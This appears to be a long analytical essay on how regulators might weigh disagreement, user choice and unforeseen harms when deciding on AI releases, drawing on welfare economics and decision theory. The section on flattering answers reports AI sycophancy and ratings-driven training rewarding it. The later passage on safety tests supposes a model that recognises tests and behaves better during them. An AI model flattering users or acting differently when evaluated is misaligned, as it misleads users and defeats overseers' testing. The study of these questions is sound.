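In the second row, the planner overrules everyone, even though both groups would gain under their own beliefs and under each other's. Their agreement is therefore not spurious. The planner may have better evidence, but then it would make sense to share that evidence with both groups before overruling them. If they still disagree after seeing it, the charge of paternalism is serious.

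The no-betting test largely avoids the charge of paternalism because it never ranks an option above one that everybody prefers. The belief-neutral criterion does not, and Brunnermeier and colleagues accept the label "collective paternalism" for it. They reply that the criterion relies on conflict between people's beliefs, so it does not rule out a lone investor putting most of their wealth into one company's shares. They also require the planner to be sure that some people's beliefs are distorted. Joe and Bob may simply have enjoyed betting, so the planner should ask them before calling the bet a waste. Paternalism is a weaker objection when a release harms bystanders, because the purpose of stopping users is then to protect other people.

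### Cases the tests leave open

In the third row, which is probably the most typical of disputes about AI, one side's estimate is below the 22% threshold and the other's is above it. The no-betting test does not apply because the more worried group opposes the release. The belief-neutral criterion gives no answer either, since expected welfare is +5.5 at one side's estimate of 10% and −3.5 at the other's estimate of 30%.

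Brunnermeier and colleagues illustrate this weakness with another version of their bet. Suppose Bob is 90% sure that the pillow contains poison, and removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to the public. Cutting it open then has a total expected value of −$35 under Joe's beliefs and +$85 under Bob's. If the criterion finds no option efficient under every belief and none inefficient under every belief, they advise the planner not to intervene in the market.

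That advice may be reasonable for bets and financial trades, but it is less neutral for AI than it sounds. Where companies can release products unless someone stops them, not intervening means the more optimistic side wins. Where companies need approval first, it is unclear what not intervening would mean. A regulator in the third row still needs a rule for deciding when experts disagree, because neither test provides one.

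### Which beliefs count as reasonable

The no-betting test accepts any common belief, including one that nobody holds. Gilboa and colleagues defend this by arguing that once people disagree, some of them must be wrong, so all of them might be. But this makes the test too easy to pass. Suppose there is a third outcome in which the tool gives both groups of firms +1, and each group thinks this has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Both groups still want the tool. It now passes the test because both would gain under the belief that the third outcome is certain, but by anyone's actual beliefs it is still almost sure to lose 5.

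Restricting the test to averages of people's actual beliefs would solve this, because every average keeps the third outcome at one in a thousand. The belief-neutral criterion already has this restriction, but it cannot detect mistakes that everyone shares. If all the groups put the probability of harm between 5% and 20% and the true figure is 40%, the criterion favours a release with an expected value of −8. Brunnermeier and colleagues allow the planner to add or remove beliefs based on other knowledge, but this brings the planner's own judgement back into the calculation. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* similarly counts unanimity only under beliefs that society can consider reasonable, so someone still has to decide which beliefs are reasonable.

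Statistics that everyone accepts can sometimes narrow the range of beliefs a regulator has to consider. Brunnermeier and colleagues give the example of motorists who know the average accident rate but each think that accidents happen to other people. Users of an AI product could think the same way. Suppose 1,000 users each gain 4 from the product, and all of them accept that 100 users will each lose 50. If each user puts their own risk at 2%, each expects a net gain of 3. But the total is 4,000 − 5,000 = −1,000 under every belief that fits the statistic. A regulator could reject this release without deciding which users are too optimistic.

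When no such statistic exists, a planner may use the averaging rule of Gilboa and colleagues. Their theorem doesn't specify the weights, and without further conditions it doesn't require them to be positive. In the third row of the table, equal weights give a probability of harm of 20%, which favours release. If the more worried group gets more than 61% of the weight, the average rises above 22% and the planner should withhold. The weights therefore determine the decision, and the planner has to justify them by examining how each side arrived at its estimate.

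### When each side has part of the evidence

Even a fair average of people's estimates can be badly wrong. Mongin and Pivato imagine drawing a card that has a 49% chance of being red, a 49% chance of being black and a 2% chance of being the joker. Alice learns privately that the card is not black, and Bob learns privately that it is not red. Each now puts the chance of the joker at about 4%, so the average is also about 4%. If they shared what they know, they would realise the card must be the joker. Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance.

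Something similar could happen before a release. Suppose a model behaves strangely in a test, and there are two harmless explanations with a probability of 49% each and a dangerous flaw with a probability of 2%. The developer's records rule out one of the harmless explanations, and the regulator's own tests rule out the other. Each then calculates the probability of the flaw as 0.02/0.51, or about 4%. If the release is worth 10 without the flaw and −35 with it, both calculate an expected value of about +8.2 and support it. They agree on the probability of the flaw as well as on the decision, so the planner should release the model according to the restricted Pareto principle, the no-betting test and the belief-neutral criterion. But their combined evidence rules out both harmless explanations, so the model has the flaw and the release will be worth −35.

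Exchanging probabilities is sometimes enough to prevent such a mistake. Mongin describes two people who each privately draw a ball from an urn of mostly black balls and put it back. If both draw white, each thinks the other probably drew black. Once they hear each other's probabilities, each can work out what the other drew. With the faulty model, the developer and the regulator have to exchange the evidence itself, because the developer would report 4% whichever harmless explanation its records had ruled out.

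Pivato and Tchouante (2024) point out that a planner who fully knew everyone's beliefs could spot the problem, because each side assigns zero probability to something the other considers possible. They conclude that choosing society's beliefs is a question about knowledge, while weighing people's welfare is an ethical one, and that a single theorem need not settle both. Mongin and Pivato's preferred solution also separates the two questions. It leaves the planner's probabilities unconnected to individuals' probabilities wherever individuals disagree. They admit that this does not fully solve the problem, but say it avoids giving a wrong answer. This separation is a good reason for regulators to ask for test results and the reasoning behind a risk estimate, and to be wary of averaging the estimates alone.

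### People who reserve judgement

So far we have assumed that everyone has a definite probability in mind. Under ambiguity, many people would give only a range of probabilities and may decline to say which option is better. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the no-betting test may be too narrow for such people.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, ask whether a planner should also respect people's unwillingness to reach a conclusion. Under the principle they consider, the planner must not judge one option at least as good as another if nobody else does. In their model, a person makes that judgement only if it holds at every probability they find plausible.

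This principle produces spurious unanimity even when everyone has the same beliefs. Suppose both groups of firms think that the first group's chance of winning could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Each group's expected result from the tool then ranges from −10 to +5. Neither group will say that withholding the tool is at least as good as releasing it, because each would gain at some probability it finds plausible. A planner who follows the principle therefore cannot say so either, although the tool is certain to reduce the total by 5. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if people's tastes are diverse enough and everyone has the same range of beliefs, a planner who follows the principle must adopt one person's tastes and ignore everyone else's. Under the ordinary Pareto principle, by contrast, the planner can give weight to everyone as long as at least one probability is plausible to them all.

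The repaired version of the new principle applies only when people agree about which outcomes are better. It then limits how selective a planner can be about evidence. Suppose two groups share equally in the release's benefit of 10 and any harm of 45. One group puts the probability of harm between 10% and 25%, and the other puts it between 30% and 40%. Expected harm exceeds the benefit when the probability is above about 22%. Both ranges include such figures, so neither group is prepared to say that release is at least as good as withholding. A planner who used only the 10% estimate would approve the release, but the repaired principle rules this out. For every pair of plausible estimates, one from each group, the planner has to consider at least one weighted average of the two. Any weighted average of 25% and 30% is above 22%, so the planner has to consider a figure at which the release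 is expected to do more harm than good.

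## Whether users' choices show that a capability is good for them

Disagreement between groups matters less when a capability mainly affects the people who use it. A developer can then defend a release by pointing to demand, arguing that people choose to use the capability and know their own interests better than anyone else does, so it must be good for them. If this argument works, a planner can rely on users' own judgement of the effects on them instead of measuring those effects.

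The argument from users' choices assumes that users know how the capability affects them and act on what they know. It also assumes that someone who turns the capability down is no worse off than if it did not exist, and that using it does not change what people want. Experiments are relevant to all of these assumptions, but some of them tested social media rather than AI systems and can serve only as an analogy.

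### What users will pay

Economists usually measure demand by willingness to pay, the most a person would give to have something. If someone would pay $12 for a service that costs $8, the $4 difference counts as their gain. For a product people already have, especially a free one, economists often measure willingness to accept instead, the smallest payment a person would take to go without it.

Measuring how much users offer for a capability has an advantage over opinion surveys when they have to pay what they offer. However, even well-informed users' offers reflect their income as well as the benefit they expect. A rich person may offer $50 for a small convenience while a poor person can offer only $20 for something they badly need.

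A more basic problem is that an offer depends only on what the person takes into account when choosing. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore distinguish decision utility, which guides the choice, from experienced utility, which is how well off the person really is as a result. (The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used the second term more narrowly, for how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels.)

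Let *u* be the value of using a capability and *h* the harm users can expect from it. Users will pay up to *u* − *h* if they consider the harm and up to *u* if they overlook it. The seller in the model is a monopolist and charges the most that users will pay, so overlooking the harm raises the price from *u* − *h* to *u*.

In the invented case, the capability has a benefit of 10 and a 0.2 probability of causing a harm of 45. If all the harm falls on users, their expected harm is 9. Users who take this harm into account will pay at most 1 in total for the capability. Users who overlook it will pay up to 10, and if they pay that much, they end up 9 worse off on average.

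Now suppose new evidence raises the probability of harm to 0.3 and the expected harm to 13.5. Users who consider the harm will no longer take the product even for free, so the seller has to fix it or withdraw it. Users who overlook the harm still pay 10, so the seller earns as much as before, although the release now reduces total welfare by 3.5. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that a developer may suffer some of the external harm along with everyone else, but it bears none of the harm that its customers overlook.

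A few careful users don't necessarily solve this. If the probability is again 0.2 and the seller must charge everyone the same price, selling to everybody brings in 1. Selling at the high price to only those who overlook the harm brings in more if they make up over a tenth of users. Competition between sellers would lower the price, but it would not make anyone notice the harm, and the lower price might attract more users.

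### Whether users can tell what a tool does for them

Users can misjudge even effects they see every day, such as how long their work takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the AI evaluation organisation METR in which sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed AI tools for some tasks and forbade them for the rest. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

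The programmers didn't have to use AI even when the researchers allowed it. An extra option cannot slow down someone who cares only about speed and judges it correctly. Some of the programmers said that AI made the work easier, which may have been a good reason to use it even if it was slower. That could explain their choice, but not why they were wrong about the time.

The trial was small, with a confidence interval for the slowdown of 2% to 39%, and its estimate is now out of date. In February 2026, METR (2026) published early results from a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. It estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because some developers refused to take part and many held back tasks they did not want to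 do without AI.

So the people who most want AI are missing from the measurements. Turning down $50 an hour to avoid working without AI is strong evidence that someone wants it, but nobody can check how much faster it makes them. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind. The survey and the trial covered different people, and the trial probably understates the gains, so the gap between their results does not measure how wrong the respondents were. But the first trial still supports the lesson METR (2025) considered more reliable, that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

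### Flattering answers

Programmers have little reason to want a false idea of their own speed, but someone asking for advice about a quarrel may well prefer to hear that they were right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that sided with either them or the readers. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants who got flattering answers rated themselves as more in the right than the others did, by 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second. They were also 28% and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair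 the relationship. Yet in both experiments they rated the quality of the answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. They described the AI as objective or fair about as often as the others did.

The second experiment is harder to interpret than the first. The researchers told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so the results compare flattery with criticism rather than with balanced advice. Nobody had established who was right in those conflicts. Both experiments measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they later apologised.

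Still, the first experiment clearly shows people preferring an answer that outside readers would call wrong. If a user loses a friend as a result, the harm is partly an internality, because the user did not expect it, and partly an externality, because the friend is harmed too. High ratings can also make the problem worse, because developers train models on users' ratings, and this may reward flattery. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering.

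### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish wanting something from liking it, much as economists distinguish decision utility from experienced utility. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for a gap between wanting and liking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager to build a relationship, and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They created these versions by adjusting the model's internal activity.

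In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But participants' sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and faster with the warm versions. People who had used a warm version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The two groups did not differ discernibly in emotional or social health.

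About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The warm versions led to roughly one extra case of this for every 23 users. These effects are modest, and wanting and liking rose together in 45% of participants, the most common pattern. The main comparison was between kinds of chatbot, so it shows that warmth brought no lasting benefit but doesn't show that people would be better off without chatbots.

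*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less social, even after adjusting for their starting levels. If people's choices showed what was good for them, these heavy users should have benefited most. However, the study did not randomise how long people used the chatbot, so people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to it more. It also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

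Other experiments found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one where talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study of a wellness companion, college students given the companion reported better well-being than those without it. A planner therefore can't presume that attachment to a chatbot is harmful, or that it is beneficial because people keep coming back.

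Social media provides the clearest comparison between how much people want a product and how it makes them feel. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) asked 2,743 Facebook users the least they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. A typical user wanted about $100. The researchers then paid a randomly chosen group of the 61% who would accept less than $102 to deactivate. Leaving freed about an hour a day and raised reported well-being slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. Weeks after the experiment, those who had left were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the others, and leaving had also reduced how much they valued it.

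People had therefore demanded a large sum to give up Facebook, and then felt slightly better without it. Facebook may still have been valuable to them, since those who left also knew less about the news, and a well-being questionnaire may not measure everything that people value.

### Using a product one would rather nobody had

Facebook's users may have misjudged what leaving would be like. People can also fully understand a product, choose to use it and still wish it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. Each person uses the product because being left out would be even worse.

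*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) summarises the average answers American college students gave when asked how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. A computer set the offer, and students who would accept that amount or less could receive all of it, so exaggerating could not raise the payment and might lose it. In one version of the question, only the student would leave the platform. In another, the researchers would also offer other participating students at the same university money to leave. In the last, all participating students would leave together.

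| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| User leaves after others get offers to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All leave together, according to users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All leave together, including non-users' answers | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The method can be written in two lines. Let *u*(1) be a student's well-being from using TikTok when others use it, and *u*(0) the well-being from not using it when others do. Both are measured against a world without TikTok, which counts as 0. Then

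*u*(1) − *u*(0) = $55 and *u*(1) = −$24.

On average, users are $24 worse off than they would be if TikTok didn't exist. A user who left alone would lose another $55, so *u*(0) = −$79. Most earlier studies assumed that *u*(0) is zero, which would make the $55 a pure gain from using TikTok.

The sample was far from representative, since only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, as Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) reported in an earlier version of their paper. Of the Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, against 57% of those who accepted. The researchers also said they would carry out the joint deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of this at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the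 platform's existence. The same method gave a large positive value for map apps, so it does not make every product look like a trap.

This analogy fits some AI capabilities better than others. If employers come to expect applications polished by AI, each applicant may have to use it to avoid falling behind, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. Someone who uses AI to fix a program for their own use puts no such pressure on others.

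### When use changes what people want

Kirk and colleagues found that interest in AI companionship increased among people who used the chatbot repeatedly, but not in a separate group who had talked to it only once. Repeated use may therefore create part of the demand that developers later cite as evidence of benefit.

Suppose someone values an evening with friends at 10 and an evening with a chatbot at 4. After some months of use, the values are reversed. By the earlier preferences, spending the evening with the chatbot instead of friends is a loss of 6, and by the later ones it is a gain of 6. Continued sales depend on the later preferences, but that is no reason for a planner to judge by them. The earlier preferences are not always better either, since people who learn to read also come to want things they did not want before.

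The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that ordinary methods of rational choice fail for decisions about some experiences. An experience is epistemically transformative if a person can't know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. Becoming a parent can be both. People who have not had such an experience cannot work out how good it would be for them, and those who have had it may recommend it only because it changed what they care about. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice should instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. On this view, a person's choice to start a deep relationship with an AI companion may reflect curiosity rather than a judgement that it will do them good.

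In *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning* (2022), Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson reply by treating these choices as cases where people expect to become aware of possibilities they cannot yet describe. They argue that the principles of rational choice can be extended to cover such cases. For example, a person might allow for outcomes they have not imagined and value them roughly by how similar surprises turned out.

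This makes a rational choice possible, but the rough value may still be inaccurate, because users of a new kind of companion have few similar cases to learn from. The reply also does not solve the planner's problem, because a user who chooses rationally at the start can still come to want different things.

Most AI capabilities probably don't transform anyone. For those that might, it would help to ask users again, after a break from using the capability, whether they want it, as Allcott and colleagues did with Facebook. A break can change people's preferences too, so these answers wouldn't be neutral. But if people favour a capability before using it, while using it and after a break, their choices are much better evidence that it is good for them.

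### The case for trusting users

Users' mistakes justify overruling them only if somebody else would do better. The programmers in METR's first trial knew their own work well. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, and their main mistake was about the effect of AI. They predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, but outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. A regulator who relied on those experts would have overrated the tools more than the users did.

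Users also learn from experience. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants gradually found the warm chatbots less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. But experience does not always correct a mistake, particularly when users never see how the same task would have gone without the tool. The programmers still misjudged their speed after many hours with AI.

Regulators have weaknesses too. Guerreiro and colleagues note that internalities are difficult to measure and that dominant companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. A regulator may measure the wrong thing, such as speed alone when users also care about effort.

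How accurately users need to judge a product depends on how many people it would help or harm, and by how much. Suppose a product would bring a benefit of 10 to each of 700 people and a net harm of 40 to each of another 300. If each person has an 80% chance of judging correctly whether to use it, 560 of those who would benefit will use it, and so will 60 of those it would harm. The total is 5,600 − 2,400 = +3,200. If the chance is only 60%, the total is 4,200 − 4,800 = −600, and a ban would be better. The break-even point is about 63%, so in this example users can be wrong more than a third of the time and still do better overall than under a ban.

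This calculation treats mistakes as equally likely in both groups. If nobody considers the harm, all 1,000 people will use the product and the total will be −5,000. A regulator therefore needs to know whether users are unsure about a harm or overlook it.

Better information may help more than a ban. In the example, a warning that raises accuracy from 60% to 80% improves the total by 3,800, whereas a ban improves it by only 600. But a warning would not help students who wish TikTok did not exist, because they already know how it affects them. For these students, Bursztyn and colleagues particularly favour restrictions on design features that make people afraid of being left out.

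## Effects that nobody has thought of

A warning can cover only the harms that somebody has thought of. Tests, forecasts and welfare calculations have the same limit, because they all start from a list of possible outcomes. If a serious harm is missing from the list, the developer, the users and the regulator can all reason well and still favour a release they would have rejected if they had known about the harm.

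### A missing outcome is not an unlikely one

In the invented case, full release has an expected value of +1 per period when the probability of harm is 0.2. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the capability causes a harm nobody has imagined, making the period worth −200. If the known outcomes share the other 95% in the same proportions as before, the correct expected value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−200) = −9.05.

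The planner who arrived at +1 left this harm out of the sum entirely, rather than giving it too low a probability. The usual remedies for a low estimate, such as checking whether the decision would change if the probability doubled, therefore don't help. Using a range of probabilities doesn't help either, because the ranges cover only the effects already on the planner's list.

Standard decision theory takes the list of possible states as given. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, point out that the theory treats possibility as all or nothing, so every listed state can occur and everything else is irrelevant to the choice. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) criticises AI regulation for similarly assuming that regulators can identify and list the harms in advance.

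Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count people as aware of a possibility only if they could take it into account in the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. By this definition, early industrialists were unaware that their factories could warm the planet, and someone who forgets a familiar danger under pressure is unaware of it too. Both kinds of unawareness affect the decision in the same way, but a checklist or a second reader can catch only what a developer forgot, not what nobody yet has a concept for.

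### When the list grows

Once someone does think of a new outcome, it needs a probability, and the old probabilities have to shrink to make room. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this called reverse Bayesianism, under which the old probabilities keep their ratios. Let P be the probabilities before the discovery and P⁺ those after it. For any two old possibilities A and B that cannot both be true and that each had some probability,

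P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B).

In the invented case, the probabilities of the harmless and harmful outcomes are 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1. If the new outcome gets a probability of 0.1, the old probabilities fall to 0.72 and 0.18, which keeps that ratio. If the new outcome is worth *v*, the expected value of release is 7.2 − 6.3 + 0.1*v*, which is positive when *v* is above −9. The rule determines how to shrink the old probabilities, but the planner still has to choose the new outcome's probability and the value of *v*.

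The rule is sensible when the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a tenant who realises that the landlord might sell the flat. This gives the tenant no reason to change the relative chances they assign to noisy and quiet neighbours in the flat they are thinking of buying.

They also give counterexamples. In one, your partner says she has to work late, and you then see her enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to warm friendship, although you had considered both from the start. Their relative probability changes because a surprise party would explain the evidence that had favoured an affair.

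Something similar can happen with safety tests. Suppose a developer first thinks a model is equally likely to be harmless or harmful, and good test results move the ratio of these probabilities to 4 to 1. Then a colleague points out that the model may recognise tests and behave better during them. If the developer decides that this makes the results worthless, the ratio should return to 1 to 1, and the expected value of release falls from +1 to −12.5. Reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio at 4 to 1.

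Defenders of the rule could say that the developer first adds to the list of possibilities, keeping the ratios intact, and then reassesses the evidence. Steele and Stefánsson reply that only the new possibility prompts the second step. On either description, the practical advice is to recheck old evidence whenever the list grows.

In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) works out which probability ratios should stay the same when someone learns of possibilities they had never considered. Suppose a patient thinks diseases A, B and C have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The doctor then explains that C has two variants, which the patient had never heard of, and that the test results rule out one of them. If the patient considers the variants equally likely, the probabilities become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The ratio of A to B is still 2:1, because the results did not rule out any part of either,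 but the ratio of A to C has risen from 2:1 to 4:1. When evidence rules out part of every old possibility, Piermont's rule lets all the ratios change. Learning that a model recognises tests is evidence of this kind, because it rules out both harmless and harmful models that don't.

### "Something else happens"

A planner who expects the list to grow could add a final entry, which decision theorists call a catch-all, for everything not yet on it. It isn't obvious what this entry means, and Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can grasp all the other ways the world might turn out. They defend a more modest version that covers only what people suspect they have left out. For example, a commuter might allow for "some unusual road incident" without saying what it would be.

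The catch-all also needs a probability and a value. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, build both into a formula that, for a single choice, amounts to

value of an action = ξ*v** + (1 − ξ) × ordinary expected value,

where ξ is the person's guess at how likely the action is to bring a surprise, and *v** is their guess at the value of what they cannot foresee. Different actions can have different values of ξ, so a new kind of capability can get a higher one than a routine update.

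Past surprises offer some guidance on ξ. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies rules for predicting whether the next observation will be of a new kind. The oldest, from the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, gives a probability of 1/(*T* + 1) after *T* observations. A more general rule also takes account of the number of different kinds seen so far, *k*:

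probability of something new = (α*k* + θ) / (*T* + θ).

Here θ reflects how much novelty the person expected at the start, and α reflects how strongly past novelty raises the chance of more. Suppose a regulator has recorded the main effect of each of 20 releases and found 5 different kinds. De Morgan's rule, in which α is 0 and θ is 1, gives a 1 in 21 chance that the next release will have a new kind of effect. Raising α to 0.5 increases that chance to 1 in 6. If the ordinary expected value is +1, release is worthwhile when *v** is above −20 under De Morgan's rule, but *v** must be above −5 with the higher α.

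The record does not determine α, so two regulators with the same record can choose different values and reach different decisions. These rules also assume that each observation arises in much the same way as the last. That is plausible for a series of similar chatbots, but much less so when each model can do things its predecessors could not.

A figure for *v** is even harder to find. *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events* (2013) proposes giving unforeseen events the same utility as similar foreseen ones. If the unforeseen effects resemble the whole list, *v** is +1 and the catch-all makes no difference. If they resemble only the known harm, *v** is −35, and with a 1 in 21 chance of a surprise the value of release falls to about −0.7. So the result depends on which foreseen effects the planner considers similar.

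Karni and Vierø take the value a person gives the catch-all to reflect how much they like being surprised in general. Steele and Stefánsson think it should also reflect evidence. They discuss solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. They suggest that a policymaker could reasonably expect bad surprises from it because major technologies have disrupted natural and social systems before. If the policymaker favours the project under every listed outcome but still rejects it, an observer can infer how bad the policymaker expects the unlisted outcomes to be, but not whether that expectation is right.

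Dominitz and Manski ask the planner for less than a single figure. They give each state a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1, which measures how fully it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these weights do not have to add up to 1. The planner then sets limits on how much better one option could be than the other if something not on the list happens.

Suppose the harmless and harmful states have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and "something else" has a weight of 0.1. If something else happens, withholding will be 5 to 100 units better than release. Multiplied by the weight of 0.1, this advantage is 0.5 to 10. Release is better by 1 in the weighted sum of the known states, and 1 lies inside that range, so the planner can't tell from the weighted sum whether to release. If the lower limit were 20 instead of 5, the weighted advantage of withholding would be at least 2, which is more than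 1, and the planner should withhold.

A planner can also use minimax regret, choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how far an option falls short of the best one in a given state. Among the known states alone, the largest weighted regret is 0.2 × 35 = 7 for release and 0.8 × 10 = 8 for withholding, so the rule favours release. Adding the catch-all raises the largest weighted regret for release to 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the rule then favours withholding because of the worst imaginable surprise. Dominitz and Manski admit that a planner may find the weight of 0.1 difficult to choose, and the limit of 100 can hardly be easier.

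### What it is worth to lengthen the list

A developer can try to find some of the outcomes nobody has thought of, instead of guessing at them. *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) compares the value of discovering that a possibility exists with the value of learning which known possibility is true.

The model has two equally likely states. Suppose, for example, that a new chatbot will lead either to fraud or to emotional dependence, and the developer has a fixed budget for safeguards. The developer gets a return of 2 if it spends the whole budget on the problem that occurs and 0 if it spends everything on the other. If it splits the budget equally, it gets *m* either way, where *m* is between 1 and 2.

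A developer who has thought only of fraud prepares only for fraud, and its expected return is half of 2, or 1. One that knows about both problems but not which will occur can get *m*. One that also knows which will occur gets 2. Therefore

value of awareness = *m* − 1,
value of information = 2 − *m*,

and the two add up to 1 whatever *m* is.

| | Safeguards compete for money | Intermediate case | One safeguard covers both |
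|---|---|---|---|
| Return from preparing for both (*m*) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Value of awareness | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value of information | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Testing for known harms provides information, while open-ended monitoring mainly provides awareness. Such monitoring includes reading complaints, looking into odd patterns of use and inviting outsiders to report anything strange. In the model, testing is worth more when paying for one safeguard leaves less money for another, because the developer needs to know which one to buy. Monitoring is worth more when one affordable measure would deal with both problems but the developer has not seen the need for it.

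Spending on testing does not necessarily make monitoring less useful. The total stays the same when the available safeguards change, but not when the developer moves money between testing and monitoring. Testing also depends on awareness, since nobody can design a test for dependence before thinking of it.

The total does change with the probabilities. If fraud has a probability of 0.9 and dependence 0.1, Quiggin's general formula gives 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.36. This figure depends on the model's assumption that returns never fall below zero, which means overlooking a problem can't reduce the return by more than 2. If an overlooked problem could cause a loss of 35, awareness would be worth far more, so rare problems may still be worth looking for.

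Quiggin also considers people who don't distinguish between the two states and look only at options that work equally well in both. In this example, they would choose the even split anyway, so awareness would be worth nothing to them. Similarly, a developer that can switch off a hosted model has some protection against harms it has never imagined, even if it built the switch for another reason.

Monitoring can reveal unforeseen effects only if its results would look different when the developer is wrong. Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with two stories. In the first, a colonial governor in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding them. The snake population grew, so the governor could see that something was wrong. In the second, an imaginary tribe prays every morning for the sun to rise, and it always does. Because they never skip the prayer, they never learn that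 it makes no difference. A developer that counts only requests for help with weapons is in a similar position to the tribe if the real harm is that users are losing touch with their families, because the counts will look as expected however bad that harm gets.

### The argument for precaution

In *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) argue that planners who cannot list every outcome may do better by restricting their options before they calculate expected values. Their argument starts from past surprises, whereas other economists derive precaution from the value of waiting for information.

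People who have repeatedly discovered possibilities they had missed have reason to think they are still missing some. They can't identify the missing possibilities this way, but they can judge where to expect them. A list of possible effects may be complete enough for practical purposes when the activity is familiar and has a well-developed theory behind it, but probably not when the capability is of a new kind.

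If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks will understate the drawbacks of poorly understood options. A planner comparing a familiar product with a novel one will see nearly all of the familiar product's drawbacks but only some of the novel one's. The novel product will therefore look better than it is, and a rule that counts against novel products can offset this bias.

The rule never looks worthwhile in the planner's own calculations, because it can only remove the option that looks best to the planner. Grant and Quiggin therefore judge it from the position of an observer who knows the full list. They give two forms of the rule, and both apply only where there is a secure option, meaning one that surprises cannot affect.

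- **Strong form:** exclude every option that is open to unfavourable surprises.
- **Modified form:** exclude those options unless they include a fallback that limits the loss.

The invented case shows how the two forms differ over a single period. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the capability has a hazard that would raise the damage from 45 to 200. The probability of damage is 0.2 either way. Release is worth 10 − 0.2 × 45 = +1 without the hazard and 10 − 0.2 × 200 = −30 with it. The planner has not thought of the hazard, but a study costing 0.3 would reveal it.

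| Rule | What the planner does | Value on the planner's list | Value on the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | Releases without a study | +1 | −2.1 |
| Strong form | Withholds without a study | 0 | 0 |
| Modified form | Studies, then releases unless a hazard appears | +0.7 | +0.6 |

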